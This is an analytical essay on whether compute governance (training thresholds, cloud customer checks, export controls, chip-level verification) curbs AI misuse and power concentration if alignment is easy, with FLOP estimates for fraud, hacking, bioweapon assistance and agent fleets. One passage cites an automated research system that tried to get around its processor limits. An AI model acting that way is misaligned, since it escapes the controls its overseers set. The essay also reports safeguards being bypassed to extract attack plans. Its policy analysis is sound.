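# Does compute governance limit misuse and power concentration if alignment is easy?

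## What remains to be solved if alignment is easy?

Compute governance is the attempt to govern artificial intelligence (AI) through the hardware it runs on. In this field, "compute" means both the chips and data centres that train and run AI systems and the amount of calculation they perform. A government might require companies to report their largest training runs, cloud providers to identify their biggest customers, or chip exporters to get a licence.

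Much of the interest in compute governance comes from people who fear that advanced AI will be hard to align, that is, to build so that it does what its makers intend. They see authority over chips as a way to slow AI development. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues for trying hard to be able to restrain development when safety requires it, while accepting that the trade-offs may sometimes count against doing so. Supporters often add that the same controls would be useful even if alignment proves easy, because criminals and would-be autocrats need chips too. We call the combined position the insurance claim, which holds that compute governance is worth building now because it helps whether alignment turns out to be hard or easy.

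*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a single mechanism inside AI chips that could be used against terrorists, loss of control over AI, and upsets in the balance of power between states. It concedes that all these risks are speculative to some degree, but argues for building the mechanism now because it is flexible enough to be directed at whichever danger turns out to be real. The treaty proposal *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is motivated mainly by the concern that alignment is hard, but it also argues that an aligned superintelligence could concentrate power dangerously.

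Compute governance reduces privacy, restricts trade and gives officials new powers, whether alignment is easy or hard. The argument that it is worthwhile insurance even if alignment is easy therefore needs more than a story in which chips matter. It rests on two claims that evidence could count against. The misuse claim is that compute governance restrains people who would use AI to do harm. Lennart Heim, a researcher on compute, defends something like this in the interview *On the compute governance era and what has to come after*, where he explains why limiting access to supercomputers may offer the best chance of keeping dangerous capabilities out of the wrong hands. The concentration claim is that compute governance keeps a person, company or government from using AI to gather too much power.

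### An AI that does what its operator wants

In an easy-alignment world, AI systems reliably do what their operators intend, so the main dangers come from human choices. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, similarly call a system aligned when its efforts go towards "what its designers/users want it to do". A system can meet this definition even if its designers or users want to do harm. An AI that obeys its operator will obey an extortionist, a company head who wants to ruin a rival, or a president trying to stay in office after losing an election. Alignment methods can also be used directly for abuse. *Position* (2026), a paper on what these methods offer to censors, treats their deliberate misuse as a real risk, but not as a reason to stop alignment research.

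Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung go further and argue that alignment makes some misuse possible. Their argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI superior to humans at virtually every intellectual task. Someone who wants to set up a dictatorship with an AGI's help needs the AGI to carry out the plan. If the AGI has other goals, the plan fails, though a misaligned AGI poses a different danger to everyone. If it is aligned, the person who controls it may hold far more power than any present technology confers, and where several people each control an AGI, any one of them might try to subjugate the rest. They conclude that good governance seems essential to reducing this risk.

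The term "designers/users" groups together people who can want different things. If alignment is easy, a developer who wants a model that refuses to help criminals will get one. That is a real protection against misuse by anyone who reaches the model through the developer's own service, but it doesn't constrain a thief who copies and retrains the model, or the developer itself. In its principles, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, lists an illegitimate seizure of power by a group of humans among the most catastrophic outcomes and names itself as a possible culprit. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces the passage. Writing this down is commendable, but Anthropic could change its own principles.

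### How easy is "easy"?

*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* ranks possible futures by the technique that would suffice to align transformative AI, and "easy" means levels 1 to 3. At level 1, alignment comes by default, and even superhuman systems follow the common-sense meaning of their instructions. Level 2 requires reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Level 3 adds feedback from other AI systems to cover cases that human judges miss. From level 4 onwards, good behaviour under ordinary human testing proves little, because the system may have learned to look good to its testers, and at level 10 alignment is impossible.

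Things still go wrong at those levels. *How difficult is AI Alignment?*, a follow-up to the scale, gives the example of an automated research system that tried to get around limits on its processor use because its designers had left those limits out of its goal. Ordinary debugging fixes such faults if someone makes the effort and progress is not too fast. The follow-up also keeps competitive pressure separate from alignment. If companies knowingly hand decisions to AI systems with crude goals because their rivals are doing so, the problem is the companies' choice rather than a technical failure.

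Even if alignment is easy, AI operators may not be good, access to AI may be uneven, and people may not know that alignment is easy. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes comparable "optimistic scenarios", in which the main risks include intentional misuse, widespread automation and shifts in international power. It also warns that the most pessimistic scenarios might look the same as these until very powerful systems exist. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*.

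By the reasoning in *Ten Levels*, the risk of people misusing an aligned AI doesn't depend on how hard it was to align. If alignment is easy, misuse therefore makes up a larger share of the total risk, even though the risk of misuse stays the same. But Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that easier alignment makes it more likely that an obedient AI exists for someone to misuse, so the risk of misuse probably grows too.

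### What compute is, and why it is governable

Training produces a model by adjusting billions of numbers, the model's parameters, until the model performs well on its training data. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a question. The unit for both is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb for language models is that training takes six FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text, and inference takes two FLOP per parameter for each token the model processes. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text therefore takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Writing a 1,000-token answer with that model takes about 2 × 10¹¹ × 10³ = 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, so the training run uses as much compute as writing about 30 billion such answers.

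Most AI compute goes to inference because so many people use the models, but any single user needs very little of it. An afternoon of misuse by one customer is therefore easier to hide than a large training run.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard account of why compute is governable, based on four properties. Compute is detectable because large clusters use a lot of power. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, an AI chip designed by the American company Nvidia, draws more than 25 megawatts even before cooling. Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. It is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips, look up their speed and work out what they could do. At the speed and 30% utilisation that Sastry and colleagues assume, those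 20,000 chips would need a little over six months to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. Finally, the supply of compute is concentrated. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. In 2024, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip.

Sastry and colleagues rate compute, data, algorithms, human talent and trained models on four properties, and compute rates highest. Trained models rate low on two of the four, detectability and quantifiability. This is a problem for the claim that compute governance limits misuse, because if alignment is easy, the trained model is what a criminal wants.

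In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of a longer paper, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues describe three uses of compute as a policy tool. Visibility is knowing who develops and runs advanced AI, and how. Allocation is steering compute towards some people and projects and away from others, by subsidy or refusal. Enforcement is preventing or responding to breaches of the rules, for example by cutting off an offender's access to compute. All three can do harm, and the group warns that intrusive measures risk "infringing on civil liberties, propping up the powerful, and entrenching authoritarian regimes". They also point out that several of the full paper's nineteen authors were at OpenAI, a leading AI developer, and say that suspicion about this is healthy.

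### The instruments

A training-compute threshold is the number of FLOP used in training above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. A US executive order of October 2023 set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP (10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences), but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵. As training methods improve, models below any fixed threshold become more capable.

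Reporting rules require developers and data-centre owners to tell a regulator what they have and what they plan. Under the same executive order, owners of clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second had to declare the clusters' location and computing power.

Customer checks, or know-your-customer (KYC) rules, require cloud providers to identify their customers and see which ones use large amounts of compute. Providers already know how many chips each customer rents, what type they are and for how long, so they can do these checks without reading anyone's data.

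Export licences let a government decide which foreign buyers may have advanced chips. The United States restricted sales to China in October 2022. It tightened the rules a year later and then extended them to chips with advanced high-bandwidth memory, according to CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank.

Hardware controls would enforce rules at the chip itself. In the design that Petrie and colleagues propose, a second processor sits in a sealed case with the AI chip, verifies what the chip is doing and can block work that breaks a rule. Engineers would first have to make the case tamper-proof, possibly against attacks by states, and protect chip owners' privacy. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists both as open challenges.

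### Spread compute out, or keep it in few hands?

The same policy can sometimes limit both misuse and the concentration of power. A duty to report training runs, for example, might reveal both a terrorist group's run and a large company's secret one. But the two goals conflict over how to allocate compute. The obvious way to reduce concentration is to spread compute among more companies, universities and countries, but this gives the authorities more holders to monitor for misuse.

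Spreading compute among more holders makes a monopoly less likely, but it also makes it more likely that some small holder causes a disaster. Suppose, for illustration, that each holder has enough compute to do serious harm and, independently, a 1% chance of doing it. With five holders, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. With a hundred holders, it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the holders have equal shares, the largest share falls from 20% to 1%.

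Sastry and colleagues favour giving poorer countries more access to compute, but grant that policymakers might reasonably prefer AI chips to stay in states with strong institutions, which are mostly the richer ones. They also discuss the opposite course, a joint international project to develop frontier AI, often called a "CERN for AI" after the European physics laboratory. Fewer developers might be easier to keep secure, but they say that in the worst case such centralisation could raise the risk of an oppressive government monopolising the technology.

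IFP's *Faster AI diffusion through hardware based verification*, an essay that builds on the chip design of Petrie and colleagues, addresses the worry that wide access to AI invites misuse while tight limits entrench existing inequalities of power. It proposes selling chips widely with built-in verification, alongside models that run only on those chips, so that the safeguards stay in place wherever the model goes.

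If the engineering worked, this would considerably strengthen the misuse claim, at least for the most advanced models. Its effect on the concentration claim is less clear, because authority over chips can stay concentrated even when the chips themselves are dispersed. Petrie and colleagues suggest that each chip might have to install a firmware update about every three months or stop working. Whoever issues the updates could then shut down other people's machines. They leave open who should set the rules, which could be anyone "from simply the owner of the chip up to a quorum of states". If owners set the rules, a criminal owner can write his own. If one government sets them, it gains power over every data centre that uses the chips, so deciding how to divide that authority is a separate design problem.

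The sharpness of the conflict depends on the toy calculation's assumption that a holder of one hundredth of the compute can still do serious harm. If the worst misuses need a very large cluster, dispersing compute prevents both the small criminal and the monopolist from carrying them out, and the two claims mostly agree. If a few chips are enough, dispersal conflicts sharply with policing, and it is doubtful that control over large clusters would catch the criminal in either case.

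## Which harmful uses need a lot of compute?

A criminal needs very little compute to send fraudulent emails but a great deal to run a million AI agents. Few attackers will train their own model, because a company has usually done that already. Most attackers therefore have to pay only for inference, which is easy to estimate.

The rule of thumb of two FLOP per parameter per token counts only active parameters, those the model uses for a given token. Older designs use all their parameters for every token, but many newer models are divided into parts and use only a few of them at a time. Such a model may have a trillion parameters and take no more compute to run than an older one with 30 billion, though it needs far more memory. The rule counts both the tokens the model reads and those it writes.

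A model with 30 billion active parameters needs 2 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁸ = 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to generate 100 million tokens, or about 75 million words of English. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at best, but text generation rarely comes close to that speed because fetching parameters from memory takes much of the time. At an assumed 10% of peak speed, the job would take about 17 hours on one chip. The 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in the 2023 US executive order is about 17 million times the compute this job needs.

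### Fraud, fake images and propaganda

*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), from the American policy research institute RAND, measures how fast capable models are shrinking and then estimates the compute needed for four kinds of digital crime.

For the first part, Puri took the scores of more than 5,000 open models from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Each score is a model's average on six tests of reasoning, mathematics, knowledge and following instructions. Puri then asked how large a model had to be to beat a given score at a given date. The size needed to score 35% fell roughly tenfold within a year, and the size needed for the other four scores Puri examined also fell. These are modest scores (the best model on the leaderboard had 52%), and Puri grants that developers may have tuned their models to the tests. Prices for closed models fell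 as well. OpenAI charged $120 for a million tokens of GPT-4's output in early 2023, and its later GPT-4.1, which does about as well on many tests, costs around a fifteenth of that.

The second part simulates a phishing campaign, a network of propaganda bots, a voice-cloning fraud and the mass production of sexual deepfakes. Puri based the scale of each on real events, because otherwise one could get any compute estimate by changing the number of messages. The phishing campaign resembles a 2015 fraud that cost Ubiquiti more than $46 million, and the bots post about as much as a network that sent some 65,000 tweets about Brexit. Those tweets probably didn't change many votes, but that doesn't affect the compute estimate.

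Puri measured how much compute each step takes on a V100, an Nvidia chip from 2017, using models with no more than 30 billion parameters. The simulation then varied the size of the model, the length of the messages and the duration of the campaign. Puri multiplied every upper bound by ten to allow for work the simulation left out, such as research on the victims. Ten V100s, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, still provide more compute than the upper bound for all four campaigns.

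The inference rule gives a similar result. Puri's bots write 50,000 to 100,000 posts of 50 to 100 tokens each, using models with 2 to 30 billion parameters. This takes between 10¹⁶ and 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. A single H100 at 10% utilisation would finish the largest version in under two hours.

Puri estimated the compute for five ordinary workloads and reports that each one needs more than any of the attacks, so lowering the thresholds enough to cover the attacks would also cover those workloads. The table compares the five estimates with the bot campaign.

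| Workload | Estimated FLOP |
|---|---|
| Propaganda bots, whole campaign (from the inference rule) | 10¹⁶ to 6 × 10¹⁷ |
| Transcribing a 20-seat call centre's calls for 8 hours | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ |
| Screening a 1,000-person company's email for 8 hours | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ |
| Recognising objects during 4 hours of autonomous driving | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ |
| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins | 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ |
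| Training a recommendation engine once | 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ |

On these figures Puri's claim is too strong, because the call centre and the email screening use far less compute than the bots. The email estimate also seems to contain an error. A thousand employees with 100 emails of 100 tokens each make 10 million tokens, not Puri's 800,000. The corrected figure is about 10¹⁶ FLOP, level with the smallest bot campaign. But the argument against lower thresholds still holds, because it depends only on some businesses using at least as much compute as some criminals, which they clearly do.

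A reporting threshold low enough to cover the smallest bot campaign would be 10¹⁶ FLOP, which one H100 at 10% utilisation reaches in less than two minutes. Nearly every organisation that uses AI would have to file reports constantly. The regulator would still have to look at what the compute was for, because a criminal job and a legitimate one can use the same amount.

Lowering a training-compute threshold has much the same problem. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵. A threshold of 10²⁴ would cover that model, but also many that companies use for translation or customer service. Models that generate fake voices and images can be far smaller. Puri cites an experiment in which people recognised fake audio only about 60% of the time, and some of the models that produced such audio have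 fewer than 10 million parameters.

The study's weakest point is its assumption that small models are good enough to carry out these campaigns, which Puri admits is "not totally proven". Puri cites direct evidence for political persuasion, an experiment in which a model with 7 billion parameters persuaded people better than a human control group did. The evidence for phishing is indirect, because that experiment used Claude 3.5, a large closed model. To connect the result to small models, Puri notes that several open models with under 32 billion parameters have since passed Claude 3.5 in a public chatbot ranking, though people who vote in such rankings aren't judging how well a model commits fraud. Still, if models have kept shrinking at roughly the rate Puri measured, the assumption is safer now than when Puri made it.

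The study also counts only the compute needed to generate content. It assumes the phisher already has access to the company's email accounts, and getting that access may be most of the work. The attacks are therefore harder than the chip count suggests, but the extra difficulty has nothing to do with compute, so it doesn't make chip controls any better at stopping fraud.

Terrorist propaganda belongs in the same category. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how generative AI has cut the cost of producing persuasive text, images and video. It predicts that extremists will use whatever AI is built into everyday software, with effects that are "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

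### Expert-level hacking

Model quality matters much more for breaking into a well-defended network than for fraud. A break-in takes a long series of steps, and a model that gets an early one wrong may never reach the rest, while a phishing email only has to fool someone.

*Where Cyber Agents Struggle* (2026) tested AI agents on two simulated intrusions, which experts had divided into nine and ten subtasks. The researchers left GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that was already old, out of some settings because it made little progress and could not produce commands in the required format. This shows that cheap inference doesn't help a hacker if the model can't carry out the attack. But the result comes from one weak model in one test, and even the stronger models in the study were nearly a year old when it appeared, so it is little evidence of what a good small model could do today.

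Expert-level hacking also takes little compute once someone has a capable enough model. The same researchers used 45,000 tokens as their reference size for one call to a model. Suppose, for illustration, that an intrusion takes 1,000 calls of that size to a model with 100 billion active parameters. The total is 2 × 10¹¹ × (4.5 × 10⁷) = 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or about 25 hours of H100 time at 10% utilisation. A server with eight H100s, which would also have enough memory for a model of that size, could do it in a little over three hours. A job that small would not stand out among a cloud provider's ordinary business. Compute governance can therefore prevent expert-level hacking only by affecting who can train or obtain such a model in the first place.

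The hacker's own compute could start to matter if extra inference can make up for a mediocre model. This might work because models often do better when they can reason for longer or try many times. If success took 1,000 attempts of the size above, the job would occupy 1,000 H100s for about a day. A criminal can't easily buy that many chips, and someone renting them is at least visible to the provider. The case for restraining skilled hackers by controlling chips therefore depends heavily on how far extra inference can substitute for a better model, which is an open question.

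### Biological and chemical weapons

Getting advice from a model takes hardly any compute. In the largest laboratory trial so far, novices with AI help sent an average of 23 prompts a day over 39 sessions, or about 900 prompts per person. If each exchange came to 2,000 tokens on a model with 100 billion active parameters, one person's two months of help would take around 3.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which is about what one H100 does in an hour at 10% utilisation.

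It is much less clear whether the advice would get anyone to a weapon. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of that trial. In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work, without human guidance, through tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet. The others could also use the best mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. Four of the 77 people with AI finished the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

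The trial found no benefit from AI on its main outcome, but with nine successes in total it could hardly have detected one. The intermediate steps are more informative. The group with AI had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. A statistical model that pools all the tasks estimates that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI's mistakes held people back, particularly when they needed it to analyse genetic sequences. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

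AI helps novices much more with tasks done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, had novices answer difficult questions and solve programming problems relevant to biosecurity. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The comparison somewhat favors the novices, who had ample time, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question. The groups were also small, with ten people on the written tests and 47 on the programming tasks. But the models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the full benefit of the models. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

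The two results are consistent if novices fail because they lack manual skill and practical judgement at the bench rather than information. But both trials used models from 2025. Some of the failures in the laboratory came from wrong answers, which better models will give less often, so the null result is already a poor guide to what current models can do. There is little newer evidence. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a trial this autumn that compared how well the company's new model and an existing one, Kimi K3, helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. The company says the study was small and its result was not statistically significant, and it is only beginning laboratory trials for more capable models.

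Chatbots are only part of the biological problem. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, distinguishes general language models, which find information and help to plan experiments, from biological foundation models, which predict and design proteins, genes and whole genomes. A biological model can matter for misuse with a small fraction of the compute of a general one, because it doesn't have to learn unrelated subjects such as law and computer code. Training a model with a billion parameters on a trillion units of genetic sequence would take roughly 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of 10²⁶.

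The now-revoked executive order partly accounted for this by setting a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP for biological models. About 130 H100s running at 30% utilisation would reach that threshold in a month, so the rule covered fairly small projects, but the billion-parameter model in the example would still have fallen far below it.

A lower compute threshold also doesn't help if the danger comes from the training data. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a warning from scientists that training on data linking a virus's genes to traits such as transmissibility could make it easier to create dangerous pathogens. Two biological models could use the same number of FLOP, and only the one trained on such data would be a serious worry. Bettelheim and Owens also cite researchers from six universities who say developers are releasing new, more efficient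 biological models, often without basic safety assessments. Greater efficiency puts more of these models below any threshold a government sets.

Using a specialised biological model takes skill, and someone still has to make what it designs. A Stanford team reported in August 2026 that it had used AI to design a synthetic virus, but its members were skilled scientists with a laboratory. These models therefore add risk mainly by helping people who already have training, unless general AI agents become good enough to operate them for everyone else. Either way, an attacker still needs materials and equipment, and obtaining these leaves more traces than using one chip for an hour.

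Planning an attack generally takes no more compute than helping a novice in a laboratory. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) describes how investigators from the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's audit agency, got viable plans for terrorist attacks out of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Juelich also co-wrote *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in October 2026. It starts from the premise that a major cyber, biological or chemical attack has happened with AI's help, examines which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might have contributed, and ends with nine falsifiable predictions. Its focus on those mistakes seems right, because when the attacker's own compute is negligible, the decisions that could have stopped the attack mostly belong to other people, such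 as whoever tested, released or hosted the model.

### Very large fleets of agents

Some misuse does grow with compute. Suppose an AI agent works around the clock, reading and writing an average of 50 tokens per second on a model with 100 billion active parameters. It needs 10¹³ FLOP per second, so an H100 at 10% utilisation can run ten such agents. A gang with a hundred agents needs ten chips, which are easy to hide. Someone who wants a million agents, to attack thousands of companies at once or to do the work of a large organisation without human staff, needs 100,000 H100s. These would draw more than 125 megawatts before cooling, based on Sastry and colleagues' figures for power use. Running them would take a large data centre with a grid connection, and the supplier would know where the chips went.

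Puri accepts that limits on compute would help here, and names mass surveillance and swarms of autonomous drones as threats whose severity rises directly with scale. Surveillance fits this description well. Suppose a government uses a 30-billion-parameter model to process 10,000 tokens of messages a day for each of 100 million people. That takes 6 × 10²² FLOP a day, or about 7,000 H100s running continuously at 10% utilisation. The same cluster could instead generate 10,000 tokens of personalised propaganda a day for each person. Drones are a less obvious case, because if each one carries its own small processor, the swarm's total compute may be large without any data centre for an inspector to find. Controls would then have to target chip sales.

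These chip counts will fall. If the model needed for a given task shrinks tenfold, the million agents will need 10,000 chips and the surveillance system 700. A rule based on chip counts would then have to become stricter to keep covering the same uses. Better utilisation in a well-run data centre would reduce the numbers further.

For now, compute controls can do much to limit misuse that needs thousands of chips for weeks. A criminal group would struggle to get that much compute without a cloud company or chip seller noticing. But large companies and governments can get it easily, and a government planning to read everyone's messages may well write the compute rules itself.

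## How long does a training-compute threshold keep a capability out of reach?

The main legal tool for overseeing the training of capable models is the training-compute threshold, and three laws now contain one.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure (Heim and Koessler, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024). The developer can argue that its model is safe despite crossing the threshold. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as how many people use it.

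California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will cover the same models, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Both laws require large developers to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks and safety incidents, according to the law firm Davis Polk. New York originally used compute to define large developers but switched to revenue in March 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* gives the cut-off as $500 million.

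None of these laws forbids anyone to train a model, however large, but a company that crosses a threshold takes on testing, reporting and security duties. So a threshold can't keep a capability out of reach. At most, it ensures that whoever trains a model with that capability has to test it and answer to a regulator. How long this lasts depends on how quickly other people learn to train an equally capable model with compute below the threshold, which lets them avoid those duties.

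### Why followers catch up while leaders stay ahead

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) models the performance a developer gets from investing i dollars in training as p = fₐ(fₕ(i)). The function fₕ converts dollars into compute at a rate that depends on the hardware, and fₐ converts compute into performance at a rate that depends on the algorithms. Both conversions improve over time.

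This has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more people can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance each year, so the biggest spenders keep reaching new capabilities first. If a dangerous skill appears once models are good enough, the company with the largest budget gets it first. A mid-sized company gets it later without increasing its spending, and eventually an individual can afford it too, but by then the largest company has much more capable models.

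The simple model understates the leaders' lead because it assumes constant budgets and equal access to new methods. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Leading companies have also stopped publishing most of their methods, so followers have to rediscover them or hire people who know them. But some tasks have a ceiling. Once followers' models write phishing emails as well as anyone could want, the leaders lose their advantage at that task.

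If a threshold is set in FLOP, only algorithmic progress changes how much compute a capability requires under that measure. Cheaper chips don't reduce the number of operations needed, but they let more people afford them. Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown 49% a year since 2023.

### How fast the threshold loses its grip

If the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor of r each year, it falls from C to a threshold T in log(C/T) ÷ log r years. If r is 3, a capability that first appears at 10²⁶ FLOP needs 10²⁵ FLOP after log 10 ÷ log 3 years, or about 2.1 years.

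The standard estimate is threefold a year, from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues that covered only pre-training, the large initial training run, from 2012 to 2023. More recent estimates are mostly higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year when all training is included, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that worries about superintelligence, used models from 2023 to 2025. It found rates of 16-fold to 60-fold a year, depending on the averaging method, and its forecast for the following year was about 20-fold.

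The table applies these rates to a capability that first appears at 10²⁶ FLOP. Its last column gives the time until someone could train a model with that capability within a year on one server with eight H100s. At 30% utilisation, that server performs about 7.6 × 10²² FLOP a year.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Origin of the rate | Time until 10²⁵ FLOP is enough | Time until one server is enough |
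|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 3.3 years | 10.4 years |
| 3× | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.1 years | 6.5 years |
| 10× | Epoch AI's best guess | 1 year | 3.1 years |
| 20× | MIRI's expectation | 9 months | 2.4 years |
| 50× | High end of Epoch AI's range | 7 months | 1.8 years |

The American thresholds stop covering a new capability sooner than the European one does, because they are closer to the compute used in frontier training runs. If a capability first appears in a run of exactly 10²⁶ FLOP, the American threshold, developers can reach it with less than that as soon as training methods improve. If the first run used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the compute needed drops below the threshold in about 18 months if it falls by a factor of three each year, or 8 months if it falls by a factor of ten.

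All the rates are uncertain. Measuring one requires models whose training compute, capability and release date are all known, and companies rarely disclose the compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tried the most direct method, which is to choose a level of capability and measure how much less compute successive models needed to reach it. The required compute fell by a factor of 2 to 400 per year, with a median of about 10, and the paper calls the method "quite unreliable". Developers may also tune their models to benchmarks, which would make progress look faster than it is.

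The high estimates may also overstate how quickly people with little compute catch up. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute at a scale of 10¹⁵ FLOP, but 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. Much of the measured progress may therefore come from running a few good ideas at ever larger scale. If so, building bigger transformers won't reduce the compute needed for a capability that a transformer has already reached. That would take a further improvement, and a person with one server will benefit least from improvements that work best at scale.

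But the experiments only went up to 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the paper extrapolates to 10²³. As Epoch AI points out, the experiments also left out the gains from better training data, which may account for most of the recent progress. Some of that data comes from stronger models, so how efficiently a trailing developer can train can depend on access to the outputs of a leading developer's models.

Tenfold a year seems a sensible central guess, but relying on a fixed threshold is a problem even at slower rates. At the slowest rate in the table, a capability that once needed 10²⁶ FLOP falls below the European threshold in a little over three years, which is not long for a law. The choice of rate matters much more in the last column, where the estimates range from two years to ten. *The Closing Window* (2026), which favours being able to restrain AI, accepts that falling compute needs would eventually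 make compute-based governance infeasible, for example if one consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

### The price of using a model is a separate matter

These rates are easily confused with a better-publicized one, the fall in the cost of reaching a given benchmark score. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, find that this cost has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004, a 725-fold drop. The cost falls fastest, at 75-fold a year, just after a score first becomes possible. Two years later, the rate has slowed to 4.7-fold a year.

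These are costs of running models, so 13 doesn't belong in the table above. The price of an answer can fall because chips get cheaper, because companies use them better, or because a competitor forces a price cut. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given benchmark score falls 5- to 10-fold a year, and attributes only about a threefold yearly fall to better algorithms.

Training compute can even rise while the compute needed to run a model falls. The example model from the introduction, with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text, takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. A model with 20 billion parameters trained on 100 trillion tokens takes a fifth as much compute per token to run, but training it takes 6 × (2 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹⁴ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is twice as much as the first model and puts the second above the European threshold, while the first stays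 below it.

For misuse, the price of running a model usually matters more than the price of training one, since most attackers will use a model that somebody else trained. A training threshold doesn't change the price of running a model, so it affects these attackers only through what it makes the original developer do, such as testing the model properly before releasing it.

### When models think for longer

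A training-compute threshold is useful only if training compute is a decent guide to what a model can do. It is a worse guide when models can get better results by using more compute at inference. OpenAI's first reasoning models, introduced in September 2024, do this by working through a problem at length before answering. Developers can also have a model try many times and keep the best attempt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that such methods improve capabilities after training, whereas developers traditionally relied on more training compute and data.

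Since reasoning models appeared, the best score on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason. This fits the idea that inference compute now contributes substantially to capability, but it doesn't isolate the effect, because reasoning models also get extra training that teaches them to use that compute well.

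Heim and Koessler (2024) cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training, such as fine-tuning and better prompting, can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. A model pre-trained with 10²⁵ FLOP could therefore perform like an unimproved one trained with between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶. They still recommended counting only pre-training compute, partly because fine-tuning typically used about 1% as much. That advice looks dated now that leading companies put so much effort into training models to reason. The European rules fit current practice better because they also count compute used for fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. But no measure of training compute includes the compute customers later use for inference.

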